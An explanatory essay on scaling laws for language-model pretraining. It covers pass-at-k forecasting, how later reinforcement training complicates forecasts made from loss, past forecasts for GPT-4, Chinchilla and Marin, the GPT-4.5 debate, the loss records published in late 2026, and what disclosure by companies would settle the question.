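Many of the tasks people want a model to do, such as writing a program or solving a problem, require long outputs. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi et al., 2025) studies these tasks using pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, one attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. Pass-at-k therefore makes weak abilities measurable in much smaller models, even when the success rate on a single attempt looks like zero.

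The team used the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a set of competition mathematics. They fitted

−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

separately for each number of attempts. On GSM8K the floor E₀ was about 2 for one attempt and had fallen to practically zero by 100 attempts. As the number of attempts grew, α rose from 0.12 to 0.375, so compute paid off faster.

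The floor of 2 reflects Pythia's training text and the limited range of the data at least as much as the difficulty of the problems, so a developer should not treat it as a limit on the pass rate. Taken literally, it means that no amount of compute would raise a Pythia model's first-try pass rate above about 14%. Apple's models, which trained partly on mathematics, scored well over 50% on the same kind of problem.

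To test how far ahead the law can forecast, the team held out the model trained with the most compute, fitted the law to models trained with less, and gradually added models trained with more. For up to 100 attempts, forecasts became reliable once the largest run in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the held-out model's compute, or about a hundredth of it. For 10,000 attempts, the largest run had to be within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. For a law with separate terms for parameters and tokens, it had to be within 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude.

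In the running example, a run two orders of magnitude smaller than the doubled plan would train a 7-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens. The longer of the two check runs suggested earlier is exactly that size and costs about $36,000. The developer can therefore use the check runs for both forecasts, as long as they test the models on tasks as well as recording their loss.

Forecasts described as reliable can still have some error. With the compute law, the errors for up to 100 attempts levelled off at about 10% of −log(pass rate). If a model actually solves half the problems, an error of up to that size puts the forecast between 47% and 54%. The test also covers only one family of models and one target.

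The same paper found a steadier relationship between the pass rate and the probability a model gives to a worked reference solution. The constants in this relationship barely changed when the fit used only models 100,000 times cheaper than the target. But its forecasts were no better than those of the other two laws, and a developer would again need the two-step method, first forecasting that probability for a model that doesn't exist yet and then using it to forecast the pass rate.

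### What later training does to the estimate

All the scores so far come from models that have only been pretrained. Developers then train the model further, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Loss measures only pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

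Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports two more of the scores that Kaplan cites. o1 scored 142.5 with almost the same loss as GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite having a lower loss than o3.

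In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether used a wider set of models to try to separate the two sources of progress. He took 19 reasoning models whose developers have published both the pretrained and final versions. The models have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each pretrained model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data. He then fitted a linear formula that uses a model's loss and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

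The formula explained 90% of the variation. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of their progress (interval 35% to 75%) would have happened with no improvement in loss.

Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov reports that using only one lab's models can change the result considerably, though 52% stays within the error bars. He is also unsure whether the figure applies to the leading labs' closed models.

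The formula adds the effects of loss and date, so it treats a given drop in loss as worth the same number of points however good the later training is. Small runs scored straight after pretraining undervalue extra tokens if later training amplifies what pretraining supplies, and overvalue them if later training can substitute for pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) leans towards the first view and describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces. Larsen and colleagues think it is unclear how much further gains from later training depend on better pretraining.

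There is firmer evidence that, for a while at least, pretraining and later training were substitutes. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning techniques developed around September 2024 cut the pretraining compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. It estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on later training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training would have given the same performance. Tripling the compute for later training was also at least as useful as tripling the compute for pretraining, and at those prices it would cost an extra $4 million instead of an extra $400 million.

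In the running example, later training at the same 1% of the pretraining cost would come to about $18,000. Tripling it would add $36,000, compared with $1.8 million for the second 1.4 trillion tokens, so the developer should clearly try tripling later training first. But each further tripling costs three times as much as the last, and the fifth would cost nearly $3 million, more than the second 1.4 trillion tokens.

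A cheap experiment could help settle which view applies. The developer can put both 7-billion-parameter check models, trained on 140 billion and 280 billion tokens, through the same later training and compare their scores before and after. If the gap between them widens, the loss forecast understates the value of the extra tokens. If it narrows, the longer-trained model has responded less well to later training, and the forecast overstates their value. Applying the result to a 70-billion-parameter model is a further extrapolation, and nobody seems to have tested it across so large a difference in size.

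### Whether small drops in loss are worth buying

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the future of AI, has argued that returns to scale are poor. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, and uses the curves that Kaplan's team published in 2020 to show that accuracy grows as the 1/20 power of compute. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. For data alone, the required amount grows as the 11th power of accuracy. Ord also notes that Hoffmann's curve bends away from a power law, so each improvement requires even more compute.

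Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, argues that small drops in loss can bring much larger changes in what a model can do. The argument appears in its write-up of a discussion by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team, which treats pretraining as compression. A model that predicts new text slightly better has found more of the structure in it, and should generalise better. The write-up does not include a measurement of how much better.

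Part of the disagreement is only about which denominator to use. In the running example, doubling the tokens removes 0.9% of the total loss but 11% of the 0.16 above the floor, because the floor makes up most of the total. Ord's definition counts the floor as inaccuracy, so any model close to the floor seems to have almost stopped improving. Neither percentage measures usefulness, and the 11% also depends on the floor, which small runs estimate poorly.

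The reply is right about some downstream tests at some sizes. On the steep part of an S-curve, a small fall in loss does raise the score a lot, as the hypothetical four-choice test shows. But each test has only one steep part, and the ladder study's average gain of 1.6 points for 2.4 times the compute looks much more like Ord's picture. A small drop in loss would be worth most for abilities that are about to cross a threshold, but small runs can't forecast those cases, so a developer can't count on them when approving a budget.

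Ord's conclusion is milder than his exponents suggest. He grants that real-world impact may scale much better than any technical measure, and that a company may sensibly pay rapidly growing costs if the benefits are large enough. In the running example, whether they are depends on the size of the business. The extra $1.8 million pays for itself if it raises the model's lifetime profit by 18% for a developer who expects to make $10 million from it, or by 0.18% for one who expects $1 billion. One more point on a multiple-choice test could plausibly raise profit by 0.18% but is very unlikely to raise it by 18%, so the smaller developer would do better to spend the first $36,000 on later training.

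## How forecasts compared with large runs that were carried out

A developer deciding whether to buy 1.4 trillion more tokens can learn most from earlier forecasts that teams made before they knew the large run's result. Fitting a law involves many choices, and a team that already knows the large run's loss can make them, even in good faith, in whichever way brings the curve closest to that loss. For example, in the refit by Besiroglu's team, keeping or dropping five small runs makes a one-third difference to the forecast gain from doubling the tokens. A curve fitted afterwards to both small and large runs shows that one formula can describe them all, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to do the large run.

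### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known advance forecast. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast its final loss on code from the company's own codebase, which it had excluded from the training data. It trained smaller models by the same method with about 10,000 times less compute, fitted a power law relating their loss to compute, and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. On the published graph, GPT-4's measured loss falls on that curve.

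That is a much larger extrapolation than the 100- to 300-fold ones described earlier. A run using one ten-thousandth of the running example's compute would cost about $180.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, using models with 1,000 times less compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and fitted a law to each group:

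−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a / C^k

In the formula, C is training compute, and a and k are fitted constants. Apple's team later used nearly the same formula for whole tests. OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended, using only information from before it began. The forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group of problems and almost as good for most of the other groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

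OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, dataset make-up and training method, citing competition and safety. The forecast graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can't refit the curve, try another formula on the same runs, or calculate how far off the forecast was. They also have only OpenAI's word that the forecast was made before the result was known.

Even if the result is correct, it doesn't show how much extra tokens alone would help. The law's only variable is compute, so it can forecast what happens when a developer increases the model size and the token budget together by some rule, but not what happens when the developer doubles the tokens and keeps the model the same size.

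### Forecasts that outsiders can check

Marin's forecast for its 25-billion-parameter model came within 0.2% of the measured loss, and it is easier to check because the project works openly. By the 6ND rule, the run took about 9 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $275,000 at the prices used earlier. One of the smaller models in the series, with 6.7 billion parameters and 7 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, which would cost under $1,000.

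With the refitted constants, a model of the larger size would have a loss of about 2.04, and doubling its tokens would lower that by 0.023. An error of 0.2% is 0.004, less than a fifth of the gain. If errors stayed that small, a developer could use such forecasts to decide whether to double the tokens. But this is one run, and it tested the predicted loss, not the predicted gain from more tokens. The target had nearly four times the parameters of the smaller model and 86 times the tokens, and it isn't possible to tell from a single measured loss how much of the reduction came from each.

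Chinchilla also tested an advance forecast, though only that a model trained with Gopher's compute would do better with fewer parameters and more tokens. The largest run in the fixed-compute experiments by Hoffmann's team used about a 200th of Chinchilla's compute. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which confirmed that the change helps but not the size of the gain, for which the original constants and the refit give different estimates.

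| Forecast | Jump beyond the small runs | Result | Did only the data grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's digit reader, 1993 | 5 times the examples | Measured error agreed well | Yes |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | About 200 times the compute | Beat Gopher on nearly every test | No, the model also shrank |
| GPT-4, 2023 | About 10,000 times the compute | On the curve, with no error published | Not disclosed |
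| Marin's 25-billion model | About 300 times the compute | Within 0.2% | No, the model also grew |

Only the oldest forecast clearly tests the running example's case of buying more data for an unchanged network, and it concerned handwritten digits. The table also probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because forecasts that missed are less likely to be published.

### The argument over GPT-4.5

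In November 2024, news reports suggested that larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI staff who had tried the company's next large model, code-named Orion, found that it improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that "there is no wall".

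OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it a step forward in scaling up pretraining. Altman described it as a "giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not top the benchmarks. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from its API that July.

Nobody published the loss OpenAI expected for GPT-4.5 or the loss it got, so readers cannot tell whether the forecast failed. In a recorded discussion in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said they had aimed for a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4 and believed they had reached that goal. By "smarter" they meant ten times the effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra operations. They described a predictable test loss as a defining feature of their approach. They also said that OpenAI had become limited more by data than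 by compute, which may be the most important remark in the discussion for a developer buying tokens.

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 supply one of the two missing numbers. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, they show that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a much later model, while GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little. The big run therefore did achieve a lower loss, at a time when the loss of OpenAI's other models was hardly changing.

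The complaint about Orion was that it wasn't much more capable, which is a separate issue from how far its loss fell. GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o on the capability index cited earlier, whereas o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o at roughly the same loss. By that measure, the disappointed staff and the researchers who said scaling still worked could both have been right. It is still unknown whether GPT-4.5's loss fell as far as OpenAI had forecast.

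### The loss records of late 2026

Pachocki published the figures on 22 November 2026 to encourage AI companies to agree on shared safety limits based on loss. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on one fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-4.5's developers had relied on the same kind of test. According to Weights & Biases, the team preferred text it had deliberately kept out of training, because training data often includes public test questions or close variants of them.

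GPT-4 had a loss of around 0.91, and OpenAI's newer models have reached losses below 0.8, according to passages quoted in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of e^−0.91, or 40%, as a geometric average. A loss of 0.8 corresponds to 45%. These losses are much lower than the 1.9 or so of the running example because they were measured on code, which is more predictable than general text.

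Two days later, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before it.

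Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan published its pretraining loss curve beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both, but the levels are hard to compare because the companies split text into tokens differently. Don't Worry About the Vase, which a few days earlier had called on Anthropic to publish its figures, argued that the trend in loss within one company's models matters most at first.

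These records show that loss is still falling on large runs, which is evidence against a plateau. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, draws that conclusion from OpenAI's graph. But neither company's graph includes a forecast, so they don't show whether the loss fell as fast as small runs had predicted.

### Why the loss might have fallen faster

The simplest explanation is more compute. If OpenAI trained much larger models on much more text in 2026, an ordinary scaling law with unchanged constants could produce a steep fall. In that case, spending would have accelerated, while the improvement from each additional operation might have kept shrinking as the formula predicts.

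Better methods and better data could also have lowered the loss without more compute. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Tenobrus, whom it identifies as working at METR, as saying that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research and development. The remark isn't specifically about the fall in loss. Data could account for some of those gains, since Patel and Han found at small scale that better data had saved more compute than better model design. A better recipe changes the constants in the three-term formula, so a forecast from small runs on the old recipe would be too pessimistic.

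A third possibility is that several years of improvements arrived together. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for this from public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date is close to the break in METR's graph. gw infers that five or six months separated Spud from the training run behind GPT-6.2, while outside estimates are that the largest runs take three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research, and then scale up in steps on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis, the explanation that others must beat, and criticizes METR for leaving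 it out.

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, fits this account, since it credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas, but an announcement would probably use such words in any case. The loss record is better evidence. If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had about the same loss, part of the fall in 2026 only brought loss back to the level OpenAI had reached in early 2025 with a model too expensive to keep in service. The flat stretch before that fall may also reflect a shortage of larger runs more than poor returns from them.

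Similarly, Lorica reports that one of Anthropic's objections to a limit on pretraining is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. These improvements would then show up together as a sudden drop in loss when the next large run finishes.

Part of the pattern could also come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact. The author of Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it but lists two weaknesses:

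- OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for that. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. A change of that size would have hidden a further fall of about 0.05, on top of the 0.07 that METR's fit finds before 2026. It would explain the later fall only if the method changed again.
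- OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. This should matter less for the trend, because every model faces the same code and an unrepresentative sample would shift most of their losses in the same direction.

Ord also objects that newer models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and a mixture of other sources were strongly correlated across 19 open-weight models, and he concludes that the choice of text doesn't matter much. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since none of the models is one of OpenAI's closed models and losses on individual datasets were less closely related. If OpenAI did raise the share of code sharply in early 2026, some of the fall in loss would come from the new data mix, and that part would be weak evidence of the value of more tokens of the old mix.

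### What a date can't show

METR's slopes measure loss per year, and a developer needs loss per token or per dollar. Suppose that an older model had a loss of 0.90 and that small runs at the time gave this hypothetical law, with C as a multiple of the older model's compute:

loss = 0.50 + 0.40 / C^0.15

A year later the company releases a model with a loss of 0.78. The table compares three amounts of compute that the company might have used to train it.

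| Compute of the new model | Loss forecast by the old law | Measured loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.84 | 0.78 | The recipe improved, and the forecast was too pessimistic |
| 11 times | 0.78 | 0.78 | The forecast was right |
| 30 times | 0.74 | 0.78 | The forecast was too optimistic |

The company would have learned whether the forecasts from its small runs were very accurate, too cautious or badly wrong, but outsiders would see the same two points on a graph of loss against date in all three cases.

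Plotting loss against compute would distinguish the three cases but wouldn't isolate the return on tokens. In the running example, doubling the tokens uses the same compute as doubling the parameters and lowers the loss by nearly the same amount, so the two models would appear at almost the same point on the plot. A developer would need each model's parameter count, total training tokens and unique training tokens, because a run that repeats its text eight times may gain much less than a run on new text.

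Release dates also cause a problem because a company can release a model long after its pretraining ended, or release several models built on the same pretraining run. If two releases share a pretrained model, measuring the second repeats the first measurement, so the line between them is flat regardless of the returns to scale.

### What disclosure would settle the question

The first thing to publish is compute. Raschka wants to see OpenAI's graph plotted against training operations instead of dates. OpenAI's 2023 graph shows that a company can publish such a plot without revealing absolute amounts.

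Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how a company could use an older recipe's scaling curve to distinguish the effect of better methods from that of more compute. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. According to the 2025 scaling curve, the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods cut the compute needed about threefold.

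Davidson then adds a second measurement, in which the company uses the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the new methods give a 2.5-fold saving at the older scale. The rest of the threefold saving comes from the new methods working better at a larger scale.

In the other invented example, Davidson supposes that mixture of experts, a network design in which each token uses only some of the parameters, cuts compute 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. A developer who compared designs only at the smaller scale might reject one that would have saved three quarters of the large run's compute. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure such gains every few months already, and asks them to publish the data.

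Compute figures and old curves would show how much the recipe improved. To test the forecasts, companies would also have to record a predicted loss, with an interval, before each large run and publish all the results, including the misses. A company could keep its prediction private by depositing it with an outside evaluator such as METR and revealing only the percentage error afterwards. After a dozen runs, anyone could check whether the actual losses fell within the intervals as often as predicted.

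To show how well it forecast the return on more tokens, a company could publish the results of two runs like the 7-billion-parameter pair suggested for the running example, along with the gain that smaller runs had forecast. This would not reveal the size of its best model.

Companies have a reason to withhold such details. Pachocki writes that publishing even the loss figures took some thought, because they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, and compute and token counts would reveal more. Open projects such as Marin risk less by publishing, so the first public record of forecasts and their errors will probably come from runs of their size.
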